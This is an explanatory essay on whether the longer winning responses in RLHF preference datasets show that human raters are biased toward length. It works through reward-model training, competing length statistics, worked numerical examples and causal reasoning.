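# Why longer chosen responses in preference datasets do not prove that raters are biased toward length

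## Preference pairs and how often the longer response wins

Companies that build AI chat assistants first train a model to predict text from a very large body of writing. Later they collect comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. They use many thousands of these judgements to train the model to produce the kind of response that wins, a process usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People who look through the comparisons tend to notice that the winning response is longer on average, and they often take this as proof that human raters mistake length for quality. To judge whether that follows, it helps to know what the data contain and which of several measurements "longer on average" refers to.

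Preference datasets are made up of preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better. The better one is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response, whether a person or a program marked them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives a small example in which the chosen answer is cautious about what is uncertain, while the rejected answer is shorter and lacks a critical caveat. The rejected response may come from the same model as the chosen one, from an earlier version of it, from a model set up to write bad answers, or from a person. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses in a pair can be wrong, in which case the chosen one is only the less bad of the two.

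### Who or what supplies the label

A rater here is a person, often paid, who compares or scores responses. In an early Anthropic interface for this work, the rater chats with the model and compares two candidate replies on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. Developers usually keep only which reply the rater preferred and discard how strongly they preferred it.

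Members of the public act as raters too. On the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), visitors ask a question, see answers from two models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Votes can also come from people who never set out to compare answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a dataset whose compilers paired answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and marked the one with more upvotes as chosen. Perhaps no single reader ever compared the two answers.

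Some preference labels come from an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a study of how to weight unreliable training data, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to re-judge 155,577 preference pairs from Arena. The judge agreed with the human vote 68% of the time. Its instructions listed "Depth and Detail" among the criteria, so a judge that followed them would favour fuller answers by design. A developer can also score the candidates with an existing reward model and mark the higher-scoring one as chosen.

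Sometimes a simple rule decides which response is chosen. For a mathematics problem, a program can mark a response with the correct answer as chosen and one with a wrong answer as rejected. Lambert describes another method, in which a developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with the letter g, asks again without that condition, and pairs the two poems under the stricter prompt. The first poem is marked as chosen because the model was given the condition when writing it, so nobody has to read either poem.

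All of these labels have the same format, and developers mix them. When a model judge or a rule did the labelling, no human raters were involved, so longer responses winning more often cannot be evidence about raters.

### What a reward model learns from the pairs

One common use of preference pairs is to train a reward model, usually by converting a language model so that it outputs a single score for a response instead of more text. The standard method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

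P(A chosen over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give each response an even chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves these chances the same. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs, which pushes the score of each chosen response above the score of the rejected one. The developer can then train the assistant to write responses that earn high scores.

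Each preference pair records which response the rater chose, but not why. A rater who preferred a response because it included a caveat the other lacked leaves the same record as a rater who preferred it because it looked thorough. A reward model trained on these pairs can therefore learn to reward any property that tends to separate chosen from rejected responses. Length is a very easy property to learn, and reward models can exaggerate a slight length skew in the data.

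### Four measurements of "longer"

The length difference for a pair is the length of the chosen response minus the length of the rejected one. Analysts report one or more of these four statistics.

- The mean length difference is the average of those differences. It equals the average length of the chosen responses minus the average length of the rejected ones.
- The median difference is the middle value when one sorts the differences from lowest to highest.
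- The chosen-longer share is the fraction of pairs of unequal length in which the chosen response is the longer one. Singhal and colleagues present it as the accuracy of a rule that always bets on the longer response, which is a good way to think of it. At 50% the rule is no better than a coin.
- The slope of choice on length difference comes from fitting a curve. Call the two responses A and B in any order, and find the number β for which P(A chosen) = σ(β × (length of A − length of B)) fits the labels best. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with length as the only ingredient of the score. A positive β means that the fitted chance of winning rises with extra length.

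These can disagree badly. Here are six invented pairs, with lengths in words.

| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 110 | −20 |
| 2 | 140 | 150 | −10 |
| 3 | 200 | 240 | −40 |
| 4 | 75 | 105 | −30 |
| 5 | 160 | 120 | +40 |
| 6 | 840 | 180 | +660 |

The differences add up to 600, so the mean difference is +100 words. The chosen responses average 251 words and the rejected ones 151, and someone could truthfully announce that chosen responses are 66% longer. Yet the shorter response won four of the six comparisons. The whole effect comes from the 840-word response in pair 6. Suppose its writer had stopped at 240 words, still longer than its rival:

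| Statistic | Pair 6 chosen at 840 words | Pair 6 chosen at 240 words |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length difference | +100 | 0 |
| Median difference | −15 | −15 |
| Chosen-longer share | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Slope β, per word | +0.0044 | 0 |

Both columns have the same verdicts and the same longer response in every pair, but the mean and the slope differ. With the long response included, the fitted curve gives a response that is 100 words longer than the other a 61% chance of winning, even though the shorter response won most of the pairs. One outlier matters far less among thousands of pairs, but real response lengths have long tails, so large datasets contain many very long responses that shift the mean and the slope in the same way.

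Comparing medians can also mislead, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference within pairs. In the first table, the median length is 150 words for chosen responses and 135 for rejected ones, a difference of +15, but the median difference within pairs is −15. This problem doesn't arise with means, because the difference between the two means always equals the mean difference within pairs.

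### A real case: 956 characters against 940

HH-RLHF (the HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless") is a public dataset of about 169,000 preference pairs from Anthropic. Oprea and Bâra (2026) report in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that its chosen responses average 956 characters and its rejected responses 940, a difference of 16 characters, or just under three words. The medians are 739 and 716 characters, but the 23-character gap between them is not necessarily the median difference within pairs.

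The mean difference of 16 characters is 1.7% of 940. Oprea and Bâra also plot the differences pair by pair, and most are close to zero, with long tails of much larger gaps. A few pairs can therefore account for the whole mean difference. If one pair in a hundred had a chosen response 1,600 characters longer than the rejected one, and the other ninety-nine had no difference on average, the mean difference would be exactly 16. Gaps that large are possible, since the longest responses in the dataset run to 10,991 characters. The averages alone therefore don't show whether the chosen response is longer in more or less than half of the pairs.

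Oprea and Bâra also do not state whether the 956 characters cover the whole conversation or only the final reply. The sample rows in the paper show the entire conversation in both columns, identical up to the final reply. Counting this shared text would not change the 16-character gap, but it would lower the percentage. If the two columns had 600 characters in common on average, the final replies would average 356 and 340 characters, and the gap would be 4.7%.

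Oprea and Bâra describe their result as a "length-related bias in human preferences". The measurement concerns text, and the description concerns people.

### Units, ties and pairs of equal length

Which of two responses is longer can depend on the unit of measurement. "Photosynthesis converts electromagnetic radiation" has 49 characters and four words, while "It is how a plant turns light to food" has 37 characters and nine words. Many analysts count tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads, but different models split text into tokens differently. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models on long answers, names its tokenizer. Counting words by spaces works tolerably in English but fails in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Formatting symbols and code make the differences between these measures larger.

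The same raters reading the same responses can produce quite different chosen-longer shares depending on whether the interface lets them vote for a tie, meaning that neither response is better. Analysts commonly drop ties before counting. Suppose 300 of 1,000 votes are ties and the longer response wins 420 of the remaining 700. The chosen-longer share among decided votes is 60%. Without a tie option, the 300 undecided raters would have had to choose a response. If they chose at random, the share would be about 57%, and if they all chose the longer response, it would be 72%.

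Pairs of equal length should be reported separately because neither response is longer. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* reports an audit of its 155,577 Arena pairs, with ties already removed, in which the shorter response won 40.3% of the time by characters and 40.1% by words. By characters, the remaining 59.7% includes pairs of equal length as well as pairs where the longer response won. If 2% of all pairs had equal length, excluding them would put the longer response's share of wins at 58.9%. The correction is small for conversational answers. For one-letter answers to multiple-choice questions, nearly every pair would have equal length, and the share would depend on a few exceptions.

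### How common the pattern is

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 commonly used preference datasets and found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones. Singhal and colleagues found that the chosen response was longer in more than half of the pairs in each of the three datasets they studied. *RRM* (2024), a paper on making reward models more robust, reports that chosen responses are longer on average in SHP, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback's labels came from a language model, so its length gap is hard to attribute to human raters. *RRM* also found that rejected responses were over-represented among the very shortest texts in all three datasets and in HH-RLHF, so part of the gap may come from very short rejected responses rather than very long chosen ones.

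The pattern is not universal. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), a comparison of ways to collect feedback, the researchers had people rank responses to a broad range of instructions, and the preferred and unpreferred responses both averaged 49.5 words. (Equal means do not guarantee a chosen-longer share of one half, as the six invented pairs show, but the result does count against the idea that every set of human comparisons leans toward length.)

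In many datasets, but not all, the longer response wins more often than it loses. On Arena, it wins nearly six in ten decided votes. People cast those votes, so the objection that no human was involved does not apply. Even there, the researchers who ran the audit say it does not identify whether length caused the preferences. A chosen-longer share describes texts and their labels, and what it implies about the raters is a separate question.

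## What rater length bias means and when it is an error

Someone who says that raters have a length bias may be making any of three claims.

- Length sways the rater: when two responses have the same content, the rater tends to choose the longer one.
- The rater has a taste for detail: the rater really does want fuller answers and chooses them for that reason.
- The rater errs toward length: the rater chooses the longer response even when it is worse by a stated standard.

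*AudioJudge* (2025), a study of AI models that judge speech, uses "verbosity bias" to mean that length itself sways the verdict. It describes the bias as "preferring longer responses when content is otherwise equal". Among pairs with a tie verdict, every model tested favoured the longer response. However, a tie doesn't show that the content is equal, because one answer can be more thorough and the other clearer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of medical answers, uses the term to mean that favouring longer responses is an error. It reports that winning responses are longer, and calls this verbosity bias because longer responses often win without being safer.

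In the introduction to *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) blame human raters who "disproportionately favor longer outputs", but they acknowledge in their limitations section that people often want more detail and that users sometimes ask for it. If raters choose longer responses because they want the detail, it is hard to say what makes their preference disproportionate.

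Only the error claim describes a mistake. A person who prefers two worked examples to one isn't making a mistake. Sway is harder to classify, because a rater who always picks the longer of two equally good responses never picks a worse one, but a reward model trained on those choices will still learn to reward length.

From here on, rater length bias means a tendency to favour a response for its length beyond what its content merits under a stated standard. Anyone who claims that raters have this bias therefore has to name the standard and show that length caused the choice.

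### Four possible standards

Correctness is the easiest standard to apply. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a verbose correct answer (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). They ask only that a reward model rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose, and write that their target is "not global length neutrality". By this test, an older model favoured length and several newer ones penalized it, so the error can be in either direction. But correctness can't show which of two correct answers is better, and it hardly applies to a poem.

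One correct answer can fit a user's instruction better than another, because some users want more text than others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, searched the written feedback of 1,396 people who had rated AI responses. They detected requests for longer answers from 24% of the participants and for shorter ones from 7%, and those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. Their search rules missed most requests, so the true shares are probably higher.

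A developer can also set the standard through annotation guidelines. Raters who are told to reward thoroughness are following instructions when they do so. Guidelines do change ratings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators who had to check for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of annotators who judged only overall quality. Some guidelines leave nearly everything to the rater. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive, a question that is difficult to answer wrongly.

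The remaining standard is the rater's own judgment after careful reading. Under this standard, raters may prefer detail, but it is an error to pick a long answer they would have rejected had they read it carefully. However, people's judgments are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same response in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% of the cases where they had called it slightly better. Raters also don't reliably notice their own mistakes. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which annotators did not detect that the researchers had swapped their preferences.

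Whether a rater is wrong to choose a long, complete answer over a shorter one can depend on whether the choice is judged by experts' standards or crowd workers'. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), subject experts cited completeness as decisive about twice as often as crowd workers did, while the crowd workers leaned toward short, to-the-point answers even when these might be incomplete.

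### The causal quantity

To favour a response for its length is to choose it because it is long. That is a claim about what the rater would have done had the response been shorter or longer. Take a response y, its rival z, and an edit e that makes y longer:

effect of e = P(rater chooses e(y) over z) − P(rater chooses y over z)

If a response wins half the time as written and 58% of the time after the edit, the effect is 8 percentage points. Researchers average this effect over many pairs. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines the same kind of quantity for reward models, as the average change in score when one attribute of a response changes and everything else stays fixed. It notes that the effect of adding an attribute to responses that lack it can differ in size from the effect of removing it from responses that have it.

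The edit has to be specified because nobody can add length without adding particular words. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* recounts the same argument about obesity. Hernán and Taubman hold that nobody can say how many deaths obesity causes without specifying how people would lose the weight, since exercise and liposuction may affect mortality differently. The paper objects that this rule would stop epidemiologists from studying obesity as a cause at all. The rule is much less restrictive for text, because a researcher can always write the edit down.

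Four common edits show how much depends on the choice.

| Edit | What it adds | Change that the content merits |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Text the reader has already seen | None, or a lower chance of winning |
| Padding | Pleasantries and filler | None, or a lower chance of winning |
| Elaboration | Reasons or examples for a claim already there | Higher if the reader needs them, lower if not |
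| Added claim | New information | Higher if true and relevant, lower if false |

Bias is the actual effect of added text on a response's chance of winning, minus the effect it would have if raters applied the standard perfectly. If padding should have no effect but raises the chance by 8 percentage points, all 8 are bias. If an added explanation raises it by 20 points but should raise it by 25, the whole gain is merited and the raters slightly undervalued the explanation.

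Judges respond differently to different ways of lengthening a response. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, GPT-4 judged a response pasted three times over against the original, and the repeated version lost more often than it won. So did answers from a prompt that asked for length and unrelated detail, while answers from a prompt that asked for thoroughness won more often. People seem to make a similar distinction. The annotators in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem. Even padding can change more than length. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), a wordier version with no new information may still differ in fluency or style.

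### Five hard cases

Suppose a user asks why ice floats. The shorter response is "Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water." The longer response adds a second sentence to this one.

| Added sentence and request | Better by correctness | Better by the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| "This question has puzzled many people." | Neither | Shorter, slightly |
| "Its molecules lock into an open lattice that takes up more room." | Neither | Longer, for most users |
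| "Most other liquids also expand when they freeze." (They contract.) | Shorter | Shorter |
| The lattice sentence, and the user asked for detail | Neither | Longer |
| The lattice sentence, and the user asked for one sentence | Neither | Shorter |

Preferring the padded copy is the clearest case of being swayed by length, but it is not an error if the standard is correctness, because both responses are correct. Calling it an error requires a standard that values the reader's time. The lattice sentence adds a correct step to the explanation, so a rater who rewards it is doing the job properly.

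A rater who chooses the response with the false claim may simply not know how other liquids behave, so even this choice, which looks like the clearest case of length bias, doesn't prove it. To blame length, a researcher would need to show that the rater forgives the false claim more readily when it comes with extra text than when it replaces a true sentence of the same length. *Style Over Substance* (2023) reports a real example of this kind. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated answers with several minor factual errors at 1206 on the Elo scale used in chess and short correct answers at 1096, a gap that corresponds to winning about 65% of direct comparisons. The same study found that all its judges, including people, favored longer texts, and that the experts did so least.

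When a user asks for detail, a rater who picks a bare one-line answer may be erring toward brevity, though the request doesn't excuse padding. When the user asks for one sentence, whether it is an error to prefer a two-sentence answer depends on who the rater is. A hired rater who prefers it has put personal taste above the instruction. On Arena, the voter usually wrote the prompt and may have decided, after seeing the second sentence, that they wanted it after all.

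### Length as a cue to quality

The discussion so far assumes that raters read both responses in full, but many may not. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators tend to skip the latter part of responses, though those who read less did not disagree with others more often. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public compares chatbots, warns that some visitors may vote without reading carefully and rely on cues such as length. It also regards many such effects as ordinary tendencies of human judgment rather than annotation errors.

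Relying on length can be sensible. Suppose the longer response is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs. One rater reads hurriedly, ignores length, and picks the better response 60% of the time, whether it is the longer or the shorter one. A second rater doesn't read at all and always picks the longer response. A third reads as hurriedly as the first and gets a clear impression in one pair in five. Those clear impressions are right 90% of the time and the rest are right 52.5% of the time, so reading alone would also give this rater 60% accuracy. But this rater follows only the clear impressions and otherwise picks the longer response.

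| Rater | Right when the longer is better (of 700) | Right when the shorter is better (of 300) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads hurriedly, ignores length | 420 | 180 | 60% |
| Always picks the longer | 700 | 0 | 70% |
| Follows clear impressions, otherwise picks the longer | 686 | 54 | 74% |

Always picking the longer response is ten percentage points more accurate than hurried reading, even though it is wrong on every pair where the shorter response is better. The second rater would not do better by reading hurriedly and switching to the shorter response whenever it seemed better. That impression would be right in 180 pairs and wrong in 280, so switching would make the rater less accurate. Reading helps only when it is more reliable than the length cue, as it is in the third rater's clear cases.

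Error asymmetry is the difference between a rater's accuracy when the better response is longer and when it is shorter. It is 0 for the first rater, 100 points for the second and 80 for the third, so the most accurate of the three has a very large asymmetry. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, proposed this difference as a measure of bias in LLM judges and found 33 points for GPT-4 and 43 for GPT-3.5. They argue that a judge should take length into account, unlike gender or race, so they did not require longer responses to win half the time. They measured accuracy by agreement with the human choice in each pair, so their figures can't show whether the humans were biased.

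In psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, a judge who cannot observe a quality directly infers it from visible cues, as Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026) explain in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*. For example, a tourist might estimate a skyscraper's height by counting its floors. A cue's ecological validity is how well it tracks the hidden quality, its utilization is how much weight the judge gives it, and achievement is how well the judgments track the quality. Chen and colleagues apply the model to AI responses. In their data, people perceived longer responses as somewhat more factual and informative, but the density of numbers and names had almost no connection with that perception.

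The lens model equation splits achievement, r, into two parts:

r = G × R_e × R_i + C × √((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_i²))

With length as the only cue, R_e is the correlation between being longer and being better, and R_i is the correlation between being longer and being chosen. G measures how well the rater's use of length matches its actual relation to quality, and is 1 here because both correlations are positive. C measures what the rater gets right by other means. In the 1,000 pairs, R_e is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. For the rater who always picks the longer response, R_i is 1 and the second part is zero, so achievement is 0.4, all of it from length. The hurried reader chooses the longer response in 540 pairs, so R_i is 0.08. That rater's achievement is only 0.2, half as much, but about 0.17 of it comes from something other than length.

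Real raters may not give length the right weight. In experiments based on the lens model, participants learn after each guess whether they were right, and the weights they give to cues move toward the cues' true validities. Scholten and colleagues note that before getting this feedback, people rely on whichever cues stand out. Raters of chatbot answers seldom get such feedback, and length is one of the most noticeable features of a response. If the longer response were better in only 55% of pairs, a rater who always picked it would do worse than the hurried reader. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI judges, which favored the more informative answer. They scored above 65% when that answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but only slightly better than chance when it was wrong in half of them.

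### Whether to call it bias

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or a standard of correctness. A rater who is wrong on all 300 pairs where the shorter response is better departs systematically from accuracy, so on this account the rater is biased. The reviewer of Kelly's *Bias* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disputes that accuracy is the right norm, arguing that people who fit their beliefs to the evidence are not biased even when the evidence misleads them. On that view, the rater used the evidence well, and it happened to mislead them on all 300 pairs. Kelly can accept much of this, because he argues that rationality can sometimes require bias, as Princeton Alumni Weekly reports.

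In preference data, "bias" is a reasonable term for a rater favouring responses for their length regardless of content. The term should not imply that the rater is careless or foolish, since a rater with 30 seconds per pair may have no better method.

The main reason to keep the word "bias" is that pooling labels reduces the effect of independent mistakes but not of a shared preference for length. If seven hurried readers judge each pair and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 71% of the time, and more readers would raise that further. If all seven instead pick the longer response, the majority will be right 70% of the time, the same as any one of them, and the developer could have produced the same labels for free by counting words.

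## Why biased and unbiased raters can produce the same correlation

In MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons, the longer response usually wins when the lengths are far apart. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on correcting for such patterns in training, looked at the judgments in which one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer one won 73% of them. Anyone who concludes from this that the raters wrongly favoured length is relying on five premises:

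- The labels came from raters.
- Length was unrelated to merit in the pairs that the raters saw.
- Pair construction did not favour longer winners.
- Length itself moved the raters' choices.
- Favouring length was a mistake.

If any one of these is false, the raters may still be biased, but the 73% no longer shows it.

### What goes wrong without each premise

The first premise fails when a model or a rule supplied the labels. *PIKA* (2025), a study of synthetic training data, analysed 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each, and a reward model did all the choosing. The chosen responses averaged 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969, a gap of 7.5%, more than four times the percentage gap in HH-RLHF. The reward model may have been trained on human labels, but then those labels are the evidence about people, and the other four premises have to hold for them.

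If longer responses in a dataset are usually better, raters who judge well will usually choose them, even if they never notice length. Saito and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers that a single model had written to the same creative prompt, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and nearly always did when the gap was large. They declined to call this bias because the longer answers might have been better, and they had no ground truth to check against. The same reasoning applies to human raters. *Long-form RewardBench* gives a similar caution about its own data, in which very short texts are more common among the rejected responses. Many of the chosen responses came from large commercial models and most of the rejected ones from smaller models, so the rejected responses may have been worse for reasons other than length.

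Pair construction can create or reverse a length pattern while the raters stay the same. In one experiment, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* kept only a tenth of its Arena pairs, selected with TracIn, a method that estimates how much each training example helps with a target task. In those pairs, the shorter response won 80.6% of the time, twice its rate in the full set. An analyst who saw only those pairs might have concluded that Arena's voters were strongly biased toward brevity.

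Raters may also be responding to something that tends to come with length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five AI judges pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the notation that produces headings and bullet points. Four of the five clearly preferred markdown, and two human annotators chose it in 57% of a 30-pair sample. If longer responses also have more headings, raters who like headings will choose longer responses more often, and an analyst who measures only length will attribute their choices to length.

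Users' goals can have the same effect. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) sets out assumptions under which an association in preference data can be interpreted causally, and questions whether typical data collection meets them. One problem it raises is confounding by users' objectives. A student revising for an exam may write prompts that draw out long answers and then vote for the more complete one, while someone checking a quick fact does neither.

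A rater can choose a response for its length without making a mistake. A teacher who asked for a 500-word essay and received one of 480 words and one of 90 is right to choose the longer one for its length. More generally, choices alone don't show whether a rater made a mistake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observed behaviour can't be uniquely divided into what an agent wants and how the agent pursues it, and that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. A rater who wants full answers and picks them correctly makes the same choices as one who wants short answers and keeps picking the wrong ones. The second description seems implausible only because of what people already assume about other people, and those assumptions don't come from the labels.

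### A formula for the chosen-longer share

For the next step, suppose that raters supplied all the labels and that nobody filtered the pairs afterwards. Take only pairs of unequal length, and fix a standard under which one response in each pair is better. Three numbers then determine the chosen-longer share, S:

- p is the fraction of pairs in which the longer response is better.
- aL is the raters' accuracy in those pairs, meaning how often they choose the better response.
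- aS is their accuracy in the other pairs, where the shorter response is better.

A longer response can win in two ways. Either it is better and the rater gets it right, which happens in a fraction p × aL of all pairs, or it is worse and the rater gets it wrong, which happens in a fraction (1 − p) × (1 − aS). Adding these gives:

S = p × aL + (1 − p) × (1 − aS)

Error asymmetry is aL − aS. Assume for now that unbiased raters are equally accurate in both kinds of pair, so their error asymmetry is zero, and that raters biased toward length have a positive error asymmetry.

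| Raters | p | aL | aS | S | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Biased toward length | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Biased toward length, different pairs | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Unbiased, more accurate | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

In 1,000 pairs with p at 0.70, the longer response is better in 700. Unbiased raters choose it in 525 of those and wrongly choose the longer response in 75 of the other 300, for a total of 600. In 1,000 pairs with p at 0.50, the longer response is better in 500. Biased raters choose it in 425 of those and wrongly choose the longer response in 175 of the other 500, also for a total of 600. Both groups are right 75% of the time, so checking their overall accuracy would not distinguish them either. They differ in how often they choose a longer response that is worse, 75 times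 versus 175, but the dataset does not mark those pairs.

When the same biased raters judge pairs in which the longer response is better only 30% of the time, the share of pairs in which they choose the longer response falls to exactly one half. The dataset looks balanced, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the raters are unbiased. So the equal average lengths that *Peering Through Preferences* reported do not show that its raters were unbiased.

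The share of pairs in which raters choose the longer response can also rise because the raters become more accurate. If the unbiased raters improve from 75% to 90% accuracy, perhaps because they have more time per pair, the share rises from 0.60 to 0.66. A company that used the share to monitor bias would wrongly conclude that the extra time had made the raters more biased.

Even raters who are biased against length can produce a share of 0.60. Suppose the longer response is better in 90% of pairs, and raters choose the better response in 65% of those pairs but in 85% of the pairs where the shorter response is better. Then S = (0.90 × 0.65) + (0.10 × 0.15) = 0.60.

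Rearranging the formula shows why such different raters end up in the same place. If m is the average of aL and aS, then:

S − ½ = (2p − 1) × (m − ½) + (aL − aS) / 2

The first term is the contribution of merit, which depends on how often the longer response is better and how far the raters' accuracy exceeds chance. The second is half the error asymmetry. The total is 0.10 both for the unbiased raters with 75% accuracy, where it all comes from merit, and for the biased raters at p = 0.50, where it all comes from the asymmetry. For the biased raters at p = 0.30, merit contributes −0.10 and cancels the asymmetry.

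If raters picked the better response more than half the time, and also picked the longer response in more than half of pairs, then either longer responses were usually better, or raters were more accurate when the better response was longer, or both, but these figures alone don't establish which.

Soumik gives a small real example with AI judges. In 25 pairs, the shorter response was the longer one cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was always more complete. Llama 3.3-70B chose the complete response in 22 of these pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24. In another 50 pairs, the longer response was the shorter one plus elaboration that added no new facts. There, Llama chose the longer response more often than the shorter one, by 44 percentage points, while Claude chose the shorter one more often, by 12 points. The two judges chose the longer response at similar rates in the truncated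 pairs, even though only Llama favored it when the extra length added no facts.

### One equation with three unknowns

An analyst can measure S by counting words, but one equation cannot determine the three unknowns p, aL and aS. Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the estimate of S more precise. If S is 0.60 and the raters are right at least half the time on both kinds of pair, p can be anything from 0.2 to 1.

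Unbiased raters with 79% accuracy would produce MultiPref's 73% if the much longer response is better in nine pairs out of ten. If it is better in only half of them, the error asymmetry has to be 46 points to produce the same figure. *BA-DPO* also gives a "bias estimate" of 0.99 for length, but this equals ln(0.73 / 0.27), the same 73% on another scale, so it doesn't help distinguish between these explanations.

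Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect medical tests. The people who test positive are the infected people the test detects plus the healthy people it wrongly flags. Here, "infected" corresponds to "the longer response is better" and "tests positive" to "the rater chooses the longer response", so aL is the test's sensitivity and aS is its specificity. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Using a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9% from a separate validation study, the paper estimates the true prevalence at 2.4%, with a wide margin of error. This correction was possible only because the validation study had compared the rapid test with a more reliable one.

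Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, note that the raw share of positive tests provides only one piece of information about three unknowns. They also warn that a test's accuracy depends on the population. Rater accuracy probably varies in a similar way, so accuracy on trivia questions may be a poor guide to accuracy on legal drafts.

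An analyst therefore has to measure p, aL and aS separately, by establishing which response is better in a sample of the pairs and then comparing the raters' choices with those results. The raters' own choices cannot be the standard, because aL and aS would then both be 100% and the raters would have zero bias by definition. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* notes that this is true of the humans whose preferences it uses to score AI judges.

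Measuring p alone is sometimes enough to detect unequal error rates. Perfect raters would choose the longer response in a share of pairs equal to p. When p is above one half, mistakes at an equal rate in both kinds of pair can only lower that share. So if longer responses are better in 70% of pairs and are chosen in 75%, aL must be greater than aS. If they are chosen in 60%, the two error rates could be equal or unequal.

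Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, could observe p because they had a model write legal drafts at three intended levels of quality. Practising attorneys compared the drafts and chose the better one 66.9% of the time. But the better draft was longer in 99.3% of the 1,530 comparisons and shorter in only about eleven, too few to estimate aS. The researchers then replaced the worse drafts with versions longer than the better ones, and returning attorneys judged 300 pairs. Attorneys had chosen the better draft in 70.3% of these comparisons before the change, and they chose it in 43.7% afterward. Treating those figures as aL and aS gives an error asymmetry of about 27 points. But the longer replacements may have contained useful analysis that the originals lacked, so Yang and colleagues do not treat the whole effect as bias.

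### Error asymmetry without length bias

The table assumed that unbiased raters are equally accurate in both kinds of pair, which need not be true. Suppose raters pay no attention to length and are right in 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones. When the longer response is better, the shorter one may have left out something obvious, so say that three quarters of these pairs are easy. When the shorter response is better, the longer one may contain a subtle error, so say that only one quarter of these are easy. Then:

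aL = 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.85

aS = 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.65

These are exactly the accuracies of the biased raters in the table, but here length has no effect on anyone.

Researchers who study discrimination have met both problems. If a bank approves white applicants more often, it may be biased, or the applicants may differ in creditworthiness, much as longer responses may win because they are better. Checking how the decisions turned out does not always settle the matter. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows this with imaginary traffic stops. Police search every driver who is at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying it, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches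 of black drivers 50% of the time. The police apply the same threshold to everyone, but the difference in success rates makes it look as though they search black drivers on weaker suspicion. The paper also constructs two situations with identical search and success rates in which the police discriminate against opposite groups.

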